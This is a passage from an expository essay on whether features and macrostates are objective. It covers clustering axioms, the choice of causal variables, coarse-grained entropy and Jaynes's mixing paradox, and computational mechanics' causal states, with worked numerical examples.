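When the target is uncertain, β also affects how many groups remain. For example, four equally common kinds of sky might bring rain with probabilities of 0, 10, 90 and 100 per cent. Keeping all four separate takes 2 bits and provides 0.77 bits of information about rain. Merging them into two groups, rain likely and rain unlikely, takes 1 bit and provides 0.71. The second bit adds only about 0.05 bits of information about rain, so the four-group summary scores better than the two-group one only if β is above roughly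 19. The number of groups therefore depends partly on how much information the forecaster is willing to keep, though the rain probabilities are facts about the weather.

A modeller who is unwilling to lose any information about Y for the sake of compression should merge two observations only if they give the same probabilities for Y. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connect the bottleneck to a similar scheme that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had proposed for scientific explanation. Some researchers have claimed that neural networks compress their inputs like this during training, but *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites later work by Saxe and colleagues, who argued that the results supporting this claim were particular to the setup that produced them.

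### Grouping without a target

Often nobody has a target in mind. A biologist with measurements of a thousand beetles may just want to know what kinds there are. Clustering algorithms group items by the distances between them, without any labels marking the correct groups.

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg listed three properties that one might want from a clustering algorithm. Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by a positive number doesn't change the clusters, so we can measure in miles or kilometres. Richness means that every possible partition of the items is the answer for some set of distances. Consistency means that moving items in the same cluster closer together, and items in different clusters further apart, doesn't change the clusters. In his impossibility theorem, Kleinberg proved that no clustering method that returns a single partition has all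 three properties.

Suppose a clustering method had richness, scale invariance and consistency, and we used it on four towns. By richness, there is one set of distances for which it puts every town in its own cluster, and another for which it puts all four together. Shrink the first set until every distance in it is smaller than every distance in the second. By scale invariance, each town is still on its own. Now increase the distances one by one until they match the second set. Each increase separates towns that are in different clusters, so by consistency the clusters can't change. The method must then leave every town on its own for the second set, which contradicts the assumption that it puts all four together, so no method can have all three properties.

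An algorithm can satisfy any two of the three properties by giving up the third. Single linkage, for example, starts with every item in its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups until it meets a stopping rule. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it loses richness. If it stops at a fixed distance, such as 10 kilometres, it loses scale invariance. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it loses consistency.

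Critics have questioned consistency most. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, point out that moving the items of a cluster closer together can split it into two tight groups, which an algorithm that obeys consistency must still treat as one cluster. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) describes a weaker set of requirements that can be met together. It keeps scale invariance, lets a cluster split when its items move closer, and drops the requirement that the algorithm be able to put every item in its own cluster. Another option, for algorithms that return exactly k clusters, is to require only that every partition into k clusters be possible, which *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) calls k-richness. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) mentions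 proposals to use the axioms to classify algorithms, so that users can see which axioms each one gives up.

Kuroda and colleagues let the algorithm return a hierarchy, in which small clusters sit inside larger ones. The knots can then appear without destroying the cluster that contains them, and versions of all three axioms become compatible. Uncountably many methods satisfy these versions, and many of them contradict each other. But each one keeps all clusters that are sufficiently well separated from everything else, and any finite collection of these methods has a hierarchy of such clusters in common. Very distinct groups will therefore turn up whichever of these methods one uses, while the user's choice matters for the less distinct ones, so the impossibility theorem doesn't show that clusters are arbitrary.

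In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Hennig (2015) argues that what counts as a true cluster depends on the context and the aim, and that researchers make clustering scientific by stating openly what they require of it. Hennig doesn't expect better axioms to produce a single right answer. For example, two people could correctly group the same line of towns along a river in different ways. A company that wants two warehouses, each close to the towns it serves, should split the line in the middle to make two groups. An engineer looking for gaps in the road network should keep the towns as one group, because no two neighbouring towns are far apart.

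A realist could reply that some clusters are there to be discovered, such as species of beetle. Hennig's *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) accepts discovery as a legitimate aim and separates such "realist" aims from "constructive" ones, where researchers divide up data for practical reasons. But even a realist needs some idea of how a difference between species would show up in the measurements. Researchers often test clustering algorithms on datasets with known classes, but these may not be the only real classes. Beetles also divide by sex and by age, and an algorithm that found those groups would score badly against a list of species. Hennig calls natural kinds a human construct but grants that reality seems to make some distinctions inevitable, which fits the well-separated clusters that Kuroda and colleagues found with every method. All of these results also take the distances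 as given, and the distances depend on which properties researchers measured and how they weighted them.

### From predicting to changing

Changing a feature that predicts the target well may not change the target. If a causal diagram describes the data faithfully, the Markov boundary of Y contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For lung cancer, the boundary could include smoking, coughing and colds. Colds are useful for prediction because a cough is weaker evidence of cancer in a patient who has a cold. Suppressing the cough would not treat the cancer, even though coughing helps predict it.

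Some variables are bad targets for intervention even when they contain real causes. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines HDL and LDL. In the paper's hypothetical population, LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
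| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

As a predictor, the total works well enough. Given how common each combination is in this population, about 61 per cent of people with a medium total have heart disease, compared with 48 per cent of everybody. But suppose a doctor wants to know what would happen if a patient's total became medium. A diet that raised HDL and lowered LDL would leave the patient with a risk of 0.1, and one that did the opposite would leave a risk of 0.8. The question has no single answer until the doctor says how the total will change. A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would report the effect of whichever diet or drug the researchers happened to use. (The numbers are invented, and later drug trials have cast doubt on whether HDL itself protects the heart.)

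Spirtes and Scheines then change the risks to 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Both ways of reaching a medium total now give a risk of 0.3, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease. In their example, it still has no definite effect on another disease that depends only on HDL. The same variable can therefore have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another.

*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post explaining a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, generalises the condition by counting a high-level variable as good if every low-level way of setting it has the same consequences. LDL needs to pass this test too, because many arrangements of molecules give the same LDL level. According to the post, the checking stops at a lower-level model that we already trust. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* also ties the condition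 to a purpose. It calls an intervention well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying that effect.

### Which variables should a causal model use?

The philosopher James Woodward proposed an influential account of causal explanation in which, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. To apply this account, one must first choose a list of variables. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the account places no effective constraints on that list, and so can't explain why the high-level explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best ones.

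Woodward has since defended several criteria for good variables: they have relationships that stay stable across circumstances, they can be changed independently of one another, and they keep the causal diagram sparse. He denies that this makes causation a matter of taste. A researcher chooses a broad aim, such as causal explanation rather than prediction alone, and once the aim is specific enough, the system under study determines which variables serve it. On this view, good variables are objective relative to an aim. This seems a reasonable answer to Franklin-Hall, though it leaves open what to do when the criteria conflict or when two sets of variables do equally well.

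Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows how hard it can be to rule out a strange set. Two particles sit at positions P1 and P2, which are independent of each other and don't change unless something moves them. Define two new variables:

C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2.

Anyone who knows C and D can recover the positions, so both pairs of variables describe the system completely. Suppose P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, which makes C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an intervention on one position is an intervention on both C and D. Similarly, lowering C to 4 while holding D at 8 puts the particles at 0 and 4, so an intervention on C alone changes both positions. As with green and grue, each pair looks contrived when described in terms of the other.

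However, the new variables C and D are strongly correlated, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The positions don't count as a common cause because they are only another description of C and D. Standard methods of causal inference assume that variables can't be correlated in this way. Spirtes shows that translating other simple systems into the wrong variables gives them feedback loops and makes them much harder to learn from data.

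An obvious reason to prefer the positions is that the particles are in different places. Changing C alone would require moving both particles at once by matching amounts. Spirtes accepts that this may settle the matter for particles, but doubts that it helps in the sciences where choosing variables is hardest. Inflation and gross domestic product don't occupy separate regions of space, and neither do IQ and an authoritarian personality. Real interventions also don't necessarily change our preferred variables one at a time. A drug could easily change total cholesterol while leaving the difference between HDL and LDL the same.

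Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general and examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can narrow the choice of variables. Another way to narrow it is to assume that the real causes vary independently. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, decompose the data into independent components to detect ill-defined variables. HDL and LDL are independent in Spirtes and Scheines's example, but in other cases two real causes may well be correlated, and a method that assumes independence would then replace them with mixtures.

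### Learning causes from raw measurements

Scientists often start with thousands of low-level measurements and no list of causes. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) study the case where the measurements are the pixels of an image and the target is some behaviour, such as whether an animal responds. They define the visual cause of the behaviour through interventions, grouping two images together if showing either one, regardless of what else is going on, would give the behaviour the same probability.

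Suppose a pigeon sees pictures that may contain a dot, a stripe, both or neither. A buzzer sounds half the time and makes the pigeon more likely to peck, and the experimenter happens to show a striped picture whenever it sounds. The pigeon pecks at 10 per cent of the pictures with neither mark, 40 per cent of those with only a stripe, 60 per cent of those with only a dot, and 90 per cent of those with both. The stripe is therefore a useful feature for predicting pecks, and the pictures fall into four groups. If the experimenter instead chooses pictures without regard to the buzzer, the pigeon pecks at 25 per cent of pictures without a dot and 75 per cent of those with one, whether or not they have a stripe, so there are only two groups for intervention.

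The causal partition here comes from merging groups in the predictive partition. Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that this holds in general, apart from special coincidences in the probabilities. A researcher can therefore find the four predictive groups by passive observation and then test one picture from each, instead of experimenting on every possible picture.

The features still depend on the target. In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023), an algorithm learns high-level causes of a target that the user specifies. In one example, it reduces a set of masses joined by springs to the path of their centre of mass, which is very useful for predicting where the whole system moves but a poor guide to which spring will break. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) has a looser requirement than a specified target. Users supply two sets of low-level measurements,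 one for possible causes and one for possible effects, and the algorithm finds the groups in both.

Eberhardt and colleagues tried this approach on the climate in 2016, in a study summarised on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page. They grouped patterns of wind and sea-surface temperature measured along the equatorial Pacific by how wind and temperature were related. The groups included El Niño and La Niña, the unusually warm and cool states of that ocean, although the algorithm had no information about when either had occurred. Ordinary clustering of the temperatures alone didn't find El Niño, and neither did clustering the wind and temperature patterns together.

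Climate scientists had identified the same states by other means, which is good evidence that the groups aren't just an artefact of the algorithm. But the researchers chose to relate temperature to wind, and to study the strip of ocean where El Niño happens. They also couldn't set the winds and watch the sea respond, so calling the groups causes requires assumptions beyond the measurements.

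## Coarse-graining in physics, macrostates and entropy

A jar of gas may contain 10²³ molecules, yet a physicist can describe it well with a temperature, a pressure and a volume. These three numbers are very successful features, although they leave out almost everything about the molecules. Physicists have long argued about whether what to leave out is determined by nature or chosen by the physicist, and much of the argument has been about entropy.

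### Why entropy needs a partition

A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a group of microstates that share the same values of a few chosen quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a macrostate is

S = k ln W,

where W is the volume that the macrostate takes up in the space of all microstates (called phase space) and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A microstate has no entropy of this kind until somebody says which group it belongs to. After that, as *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) explains, each individual system has an entropy of its own.

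J. Willard Gibbs defined entropy for a probability distribution ρ over microstates instead:

S = −k ∫ ρ ln ρ.

Apart from the units, this is the same formula that measures the information in a coin toss. It needs no partition. However, the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of an isolated system to stay the same or grow, and Gibbs's entropy never grows. By Liouville's theorem, a region of phase space may change shape as the molecules move, but it keeps its volume, so the distribution never spreads over a larger volume. McGlynn (2025) notes that this still troubles students and teachers, and that it led physicists to coarse-graining.

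A toy system shows how coarse-graining can make entropy increase. Let each microstate be a string of three digits, each 0 or 1, and let the first digit move to the end every second, so that 011 becomes 110, then 101, then 011 again. An instrument reads only the first digit. If it reads 0, the string is equally likely to be 000, 001, 010 or 011, so the entropy is 2 bits. A second later these strings have become 000, 010, 100 and 110. There are still four, so the fine-grained entropy is still 2 bits, but two now start with 0 and two with 1. A physicist who keeps only the probabilities of the first digit, and spreads them evenly over the strings in each group, gets eight equally likely strings and an entropy of 3 bits.

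The extra bit comes from discarding the fact that the last digit must be 0. After three seconds every string is back where it started, and the coarse-grained entropy is 2 bits again. A gas's entropy could in principle fall in the same way, but the odds against it are enormous. If two macrostates differ in entropy by 1 joule per kelvin, the higher-entropy one has about e^(7 × 10²²) times the phase-space volume of the other.

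The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, objected that this growth comes entirely from the mathematical averaging. The averaged and unaveraged distributions give the same temperatures and pressures, so the difference between them can't be a physical change in the gas. Jaynes instead explained the second law by requiring that experiments be reproducible. Someone who prepares a gas at a given temperature and pressure can't control the individual molecules, so the possible starting microstates fill a region of some volume W₀. The laws of motion carry this region to another of the same volume. For the experiment to end with the same readings every time, the new region must fit inside the set of all microstates with those readings. That set must therefore have a volume of at least W₀, so the entropy can't have decreased.

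This argument doesn't need an arbitrary grid of small cells, which is an improvement. But it still needs a partition, because somebody has to choose which readings count.

### Mixing two gases

Suppose a thin wall divides a box into equal halves, with one mole of helium on the left and one mole of argon on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. (A mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules.) Somebody removes the wall and the gases mix. Every molecule now has twice as much room, so each gas gains R ln 2 of entropy, where R is k times the number of molecules in a mole, or 8.314 joules per kelvin. The total increase is

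ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 joules per kelvin.

This works out at exactly one bit per molecule, the answer to whether that molecule is helium or argon.

If both halves contain helium, the increase is zero. *Gibbs paradox* points out that putting the wall back restores the original state without any work. But a simple classical calculation, which gives every molecule a separate label, predicts 11.5 joules per kelvin in this case too. This conflict is the Gibbs paradox. Oddly, the increase also doesn't depend on how different the gases are, as long as they differ at all. Even two gases that are almost impossible to tell apart give the full 11.5 joules per kelvin.

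The usual textbook solution comes from quantum mechanics, in which swapping two identical particles does not produce a different state. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argued that Gibbs had solved the problem in the 1870s without quantum theory, by being careful about what it means to restore a state. To restore the helium and argon, we have to return every helium molecule to the left and every argon molecule to the right. With two samples of helium, we need only restore the same temperature, pressure and amounts as before, regardless of where each molecule started. The sudden drop from 11.5 to zero therefore comes from a change in what counts as the original state, and the molecules may move in exactly the same way in both cases.

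### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes made up a story to show that this has practical consequences. In it, ordinary argon is really two gases, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment possible today. In the next century, chemists discover a metal called whifnium, which A2 can pass through and A1 can't. Today's physicists assign zero entropy to mixing A1 and A2, which is consistent with every measurement they can make. Their successors assign 11.5 joules per kelvin to mixing a mole of each, even if every atom follows the same path in both cases.

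The successors can get work from the difference by replacing the wall with a whifnium piston. A2 passes through it and soon has the same pressure on both sides, so only A1 pushes the piston. If A1 expands slowly to twice its volume at a constant 300 kelvin, it does RT ln 2 of work, or about 1,730 joules. A second piston, made of a metal that lets only A1 through, gets the same amount from A2. The total is about 3,460 joules, which is the temperature multiplied by the entropy change of 11.5 joules per kelvin. Someone without the pistons gets no work from the mixing, so zero was the right entropy change for them.

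A physicist who had never heard of whifnium would think this process violated the second law. The argon ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy that it started with, yet 3,460 joules of heat from the surroundings have turned entirely into work. A physicist who knows about whifnium sees the entropy of the argon rise by 11.5 joules per kelvin and that of the surroundings fall by the same amount. Jaynes added that somebody who knew A2 to be a mixture of two further gases could produce an apparent violation for the second physicist in the same way, and so on without end. He therefore restricted the second law to what people can do reproducibly with the variables they have chosen, and advised anyone who sees a violation to look for a variable they have missed.

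One object can have several entropies, depending on which variables describe it. Jaynes's example is a crystal of Rochelle salt, whose entropy is a function of temperature and pressure in one set of experiments, and of temperature, strain and electric polarisation in another. Including every variable would not give a single true entropy, because a description that specified the state of every atom would put each microstate in a group of its own, leaving no range of microstates for entropy to measure.

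Jaynes required the chosen variables to have reproducible connections between them, such as the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, so he didn't think every choice was equally good. Entropy is objective relative to a set of variables that meets this requirement.

### Ignorance or control

Jaynes described the volume W as a measure of both our ignorance of the true microstate, which he called the subjective side, and an experimenter's control over the microstate, the objective side. In the argon example, the experimenter gains knowledge and control together, but it is possible to have the knowledge without the control. A chemist who had read about whifnium but couldn't get any would know about the two gases and still extract no work by mixing them.

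Shalizi argues in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* that treating thermodynamic entropy as an observer's uncertainty about the microstate gives time the wrong direction. The proof also assumes that the laws of motion are reversible and that observers update their probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Reversible motion leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and each informative measurement reduces it on average, so entropy should fall as long as the observer keeps measuring.

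The three-digit system behaves this way. An observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, and each reading removes one bit, so the third identifies the string completely. By contrast, reading a pressure gauge does not lower the thermodynamic entropy of a real gas.

Jaynes avoided this result by recalculating the distribution from the current readings alone. Shalizi objects that a rational observer has no reason to discard evidence, and that Jaynes himself used past evidence to explain spin echoes, in which a sample's magnetisation disappears and later returns because of the sample's earlier treatment. If the justification for ignoring past readings is that tracking the full history of a gas would take far too much computation, then an observer with a faster computer could make entropy fall merely by watching, which Shalizi thinks is absurd.

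Shalizi would give up the third assumption and define entropy as the logarithm of the phase-space volume that fits the current macrostate. People could then still treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as long as they didn't identify entropy with their own uncertainty. This seems right, and it weakens Jaynes's position less than it might appear to. The argument about reproducible experiments gives a reason to ignore the history, because it counts every microstate with the final readings, including those that this particular experiment could never have produced. Shalizi's definition also depends on a partition, and it doesn't change the two accounts of the argon.

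### Relative to an observer and still objective

Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, in their 2012 book *The Road to Maxwell's Demon*, hold that macrostates are both relative to an observer and objective. Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, in *On the emergence of macrostates*, quote their statement that this relativity is "an objective fact about the physical correlations" between an observer and the world. A thermometer and a pressure gauge interact differently with a gas, so they partition its microstates differently. The partition does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and the observer could be a machine.

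*How macrostates come about?*, by the same three philosophers, works this out mathematically and adds a second way in which macrostates belong to the gas. Its pressure, volume and temperature obey the gas law whether or not anybody measures them. In our world, thermometers and gauges happen to pick out the groups that appear in this law. In a world without thermal expansion or any other effect a thermometer could use, temperature would still obey the gas law, but nobody could observe it. Our own gases might also obey equally neat laws that no instrument has picked up.

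Gömöri and colleagues also show mathematically that agreement between instruments isn't enough to establish robustness. Suppose a mercury thermometer tracks the state of a gas perfectly, and an alcohol thermometer always agrees with it. Then both instruments produce the same partition of the gas's states, and the gas's temperature explains their agreement. But two dials could always match each other while every reading remained possible for every state of the gas, in which case neither dial would measure the gas. This is an extreme version of what Wimsatt called illusory robustness.

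Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, defend a similar position by starting from the equipment a person has. In their version of the mixing problem, Alice can separate the two gases and Bob can't, so she assigns an entropy of mixing of 2R ln 2 (for a mole of each gas) and he assigns zero. Robertson and Prunkl treat entropy as a limit on the work that somebody can extract with a fixed list of operations. The list describes physical means, which needn't be human, and anybody can work out what follows from it. They compare this to special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but all observers agree on its value in a given frame. A frame-dependent quantity is less fundamental than one that is the same in every frame, but they see no reason to call it less objective.

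The comparison with relativity works well for Alice and Bob's agreement about each other's figures, but less well for the frames. In relativity, we can translate from either frame to the other. Alice's partition is finer than Bob's, so she can work out his description but he can't work out hers.

Robertson and Prunkl also deny that the second law merely reflects the limits of human skill. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, and thought that only our lack of skill stops us from doing the same. People can now manipulate single molecules, but engines still haven't exceeded the theoretical limit on their efficiency. One proposed reason is Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of the demon's memory creates at least k ln 2 of entropy elsewhere. Some philosophers dispute the proofs of this principle. But if something like it is true,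 better equipment changes which entropy we assign to a gas without letting us violate the second law overall.

### Letting the dynamics choose the groups

So far a person or an instrument has supplied the partition. Schulman and Gaveau, in *Coarse grains*, try to derive it from the system's dynamics. They put two microstates in the same group, or grain, if the system passes quickly from one to the other. The grains then differ in the quantities that change slowly. For example, hydrogen and oxygen in a cold jar react so slowly that a chemist can treat the amount of each as fixed, while the molecules' positions mix quickly. The amounts are therefore better macroscopic variables than the positions of single molecules.

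They define the distance from one state to another as the square root of −log p, where p is the probability of making that transition in t steps. The distance is capped at a maximum when p is zero or tiny. A clustering algorithm then uses these distances to group the states into grains. They tested the distance on a particle that moves at random around a ring of 50 places. Neighbouring places came out close together, although the calculation used only the transition probabilities and no map of the ring. In a model of a magnet, the overall magnetisation emerged as a macroscopic variable in the same way.

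The grains still depend on t. At t = 10, the particle can't travel more than ten places, so places further apart than that never share a grain. At t = 1,000, it could be almost anywhere, and the distances all lie between 3.87 and 3.96, so an algorithm might well put the whole ring into one grain. Schulman and Gaveau accept that the grains, and therefore the entropy, are defined only once somebody picks a time scale. They also usually specify how many grains the algorithm should find, and they offer more than one formula for distance. Still, choosing a time scale is a much smaller decision than partitioning all the microstates by hand, and the speed of the instrument often determines it.

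### When a coarse description has dynamics of its own

A partition is especially useful if we can predict the next group from the current one without looking inside. There is an exact test for this when the detailed system is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state. The partition passes if, for any two groups G and H,

the probability of jumping from x into H is the same for every state x in G.

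Mathematicians call such a partition lumpable. The groups then form a Markov chain themselves, whatever state the system starts in.

Suppose a chain has three states, a, b and c, and we merge b and c into a group M. From a, the system always goes to b. From either b or c, it goes to a with probability 0.2 and to c with probability 0.8. Someone who sees only "a" or "M" can't tell b from c, but the merger passes the test because the probability of returning to a is the same from both.

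If the system instead returns to a from c with probability 0.6 and stays at c with probability 0.4, the group M no longer has a single probability of returning to a, and the probability depends on the system's recent past.

| Latest readings | Chance that a comes next, if b and c return with 0.2 and 0.2 | Chance that a comes next, if b and c return with 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| a, M | 0.2 | 0.2 |
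| a, M, M | 0.2 | 0.6 |

After a single M the system must be at b, and after two in a row it must be at c. The merged description of the second chain is therefore not Markovian, even though the readings are correct. One could average the return probabilities of b and c, weighted by the time the system spends in each, as Schulman and Gaveau do for their grains. In the long run this chain spends 30 per cent of its time in b and 40 per cent in c, which gives an average return probability of about 0.43. This is the correct overall frequency, but it is the wrong probability after either of the records in the table.

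Coarse-graining can make predictions worse even when the detailed rules are deterministic. *Major Transitions in Political Order* (2015) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Keeping only a third of the cells preserves the broad pattern and saves memory, but the rules for the remaining cells become probabilistic. For some other systems, there could be no reasonable model of the averages over neighbouring points.

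Whether a partition is lumpable is a fact about the system. In the first chain, merging b and c is the only merger of two states that gives a lumpable partition, so anyone who wanted a two-group description with its own dynamics would arrive at the same one. In the second chain, no merger of two states does. However, lumpability doesn't determine how fine the description should be, because keeping every state separate is always lumpable, and so is putting them all into a single group, which predicts nothing of interest.

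An observer of the second chain who sees only "a" and "M" can still recover the right probabilities by remembering whether the last two readings were both M. Shalizi and Moore define macrostates this way, as groups of past readings rather than groups of present states.

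## Causal states and what is fixed once the observations are chosen

Grouping past readings is the central idea of computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989. It provides a way to work out, from a series of observations, which differences between past records matter for the future. "Computational" refers to how a process stores and transforms information, not to the use of computers. The theory's theorems show that once somebody has chosen what to record, there is a single best way to group the past for prediction, which bears directly on whether features are objective.

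### Grouping pasts by what they predict

Suppose we cut a record at the present moment. The history is every reading up to now, and the future is every reading still to come. Two histories s and s′ are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures:

Pr(future | s) = Pr(future | s′).

A causal state consists of a history and all the histories equivalent to it. Every history belongs to exactly one causal state, so the causal states form a partition of the possible histories.

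In the earlier chain, which returns to a with probability 0.2 from b and 0.6 from c, an observer who sees only "a" or "M" has three causal states: one for histories ending in a, one for those ending in a then M, and one for those ending in M then M.

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes how to find the groups in stages. We first group histories by the probabilities they give for the next reading, then split the groups using the next two readings, then the next three, and so on. One stage may not be enough. For example, if a warning light repeats off, off, on, the next reading is "off" both after "on" and after the first "off", so the first stage puts these histories together. The next two readings are "off, off" after "on" but "off, on" after the first "off", so the second stage separates them.

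The statistical complexity of a process, C, is the entropy of its causal states, where the probability of each state is the share of time the process spends in it. It measures how many bits about the past one has to remember, on average, to make the best possible predictions. The observer of "a" and "M" spends 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time in the three causal states, which gives 1.57 bits. Statistical complexity doesn't measure randomness. A fair coin is the most random process with two outcomes, but its complexity is zero because every history gives the same forecast, so there is only one causal state.

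### Why no other grouping does better

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as any partition of histories can, that no partition with the same predictive power has a lower complexity, and that no other partition matches them on both counts. Let S be the causal states and R any rival partition of histories. Then for every number of steps L,

H[next L readings | R] ≥ H[next L readings | S],

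where H[X | Y] is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once we know Y. If R predicts as well as S for every L, then

C(R) ≥ C(S),

and if the two complexities are equal (and finite), R and S are the same partition, except perhaps for some histories that have zero probability.

The proof relies on the fact that mixing different forecasts increases uncertainty. Suppose the observer of "a" and "M" merges the histories ending in a, M with those ending in M, M. The merged group gives a probability of 0.43 that a comes next, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the next reading. Keeping the histories apart leaves 0.72 bits after a, M and 0.97 bits after M, M, or 0.86 on average. A rival partition that predicts as well as the causal states therefore can't group histories from two different causal states, so it must be either the same partition or a finer one. For example, somebody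 who remembers the last ten readings predicts as well as somebody who remembers the last two, but has to store many differences that don't improve the forecast.

The current causal state and the next reading also determine the next causal state. A forecaster can therefore update the state after each reading and discard the rest of the record. Partitions designed for a narrower prediction task may lack this property. An engineer who cares only about the next reading of the warning light could merge "on" with the first "off", which reduces the memory from 1.58 bits to 0.92 without loss of accuracy. But if the light is in the merged group and the next reading is "off", the engineer can't tell whether it is still in that group. Shalizi and Crutchfield accordingly claim that causal states are optimal for predicting futures of all lengths, which they call the hardest job.

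In their proofs, Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that readings are discrete in time and value, that we know all the probabilities exactly, and that forecasts use only the record. They also assume the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time. They expect that further work could relax several of these conditions.

The name "causal state" is a little misleading. *Causal blankets* (2020) warns that causal states are guaranteed to show the effects of an intervention only if we observe the whole system. Otherwise they are causes only in the economist Clive Granger's sense, meaning that they help with prediction. The two senses of cause can differ, as in the pigeon experiment, where the pictures fell into four groups for prediction but only two for intervention.

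### One machine, two instruments

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and every second it stays or switches, each with probability 1/2. A dial shows the current state. Its readings are no different from fair coin flips, so there is one causal state and the complexity is 0 bits.

Now replace the dial with a detector that prints 0 when the machine moves from B to A, and prints 1 in every other case. After a 0, the machine must be at A, so the next symbol is certain to be 1. After a 0 and then n 1s, there are n + 1 equally likely paths that the machine could have taken. It may have moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there, or it may never have left A. It is therefore at B with probability n/(n + 1), and from B it prints a 0 half the time:

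Pr(next symbol is 0) = n / (2(n + 1)).

| 1s since the last 0 | Chance that 0 comes next | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 8% |
| 5 or more | 0.42 to 0.5 | 11% |

The chance rises with every additional 1 and never repeats, so each value of n is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many. States with large n are rare enough that the complexity is still finite, at about 2.71 bits. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the same figure for this process, which researchers call the Simple Nonunifilar Source.

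The detector's record contains less information about the machine than the dial's, because you can work out the detector's output from the dial's readings but not the other way round. But predicting the detector's record takes 2.71 bits of memory, while predicting the dial's takes none. The complexity therefore depends on the choice of instrument as well as on the machine.

Once we choose the detector, however, its causal states are fixed. A simpler scheme with two groups, one for histories ending in 0 and one for histories ending in 1, would give a 1/3 chance of a 0 after every 1, which is too high after a single 1 and too low after five. The error would show up in the printout whatever the person who chose the scheme believed.

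### Observables and macrostates

Shalizi and Moore use this theory to argue that the macrostates of physics are partly chosen and partly objective. They circulated the argument in 2003 and published it in a philosophy of physics journal in 2024. They imagine being handed a beaker of shiny black goo and asked what will make it quiver. What they measure first depends on their instruments and on what the people asking want to know. These initial observables partition the goo's microstates, but the present readings may not be enough to predict the next ones.

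If they aren't, earlier readings can help. Suppose the readings were x a moment ago and are y now. The possible microstates are those that give y and came from microstates that gave x, a smaller set than all those that give y. Longer histories usually narrow the set further. Grouping the histories into causal states therefore also groups the microstates, and these groups form a Markov chain.

Scientists often do something similar without the theory. When a system's past seems to improve predictions made from its present measurements, they suspect they have missed a variable and try to build an instrument to measure it. Shalizi and Moore propose that we have good macrostates when this search ends, because the present values then predict the observables as well as the whole history does. The theorems show that, for any given observables, only one partition does this without unnecessary detail.

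For an ideal gas near equilibrium, the current pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict their future values, and earlier readings add nothing. The observed groups are therefore already the causal states, and no further search is needed.

In a ferromagnet such as iron, the causal states are finer than the observed groups. The iron's magnetisation depends on the magnetic fields applied to it earlier, an effect called hysteresis, so an observer who records only the present field can't predict the iron's response. To predict it, the observer can either remember the earlier fields or measure the magnetisation as well. Shalizi and Moore treat these two descriptions as equivalent.

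Often, any of several variables would complete a description. If we know the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, we can add either its temperature or the number of molecules and get the same macrostates. Shalizi and Moore prove that all the smallest possible additions leave the same amount of uncertainty once we know the original readings. Experimenters can therefore pick whichever is easiest to measure. If none of them is measurable, they must keep using the history.

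Spin glasses are a harder case. These disordered magnets, whose atoms can't all settle into the arrangements their neighbours favour, can have a memory that lasts for geological ages. Shalizi and Moore reply that a spin glass has many temporary resting arrangements, and that the current probabilities of these arrangements together contain everything about the past that matters. This answers the objection in principle, but replaces a few simple observables with an enormous number of variables.

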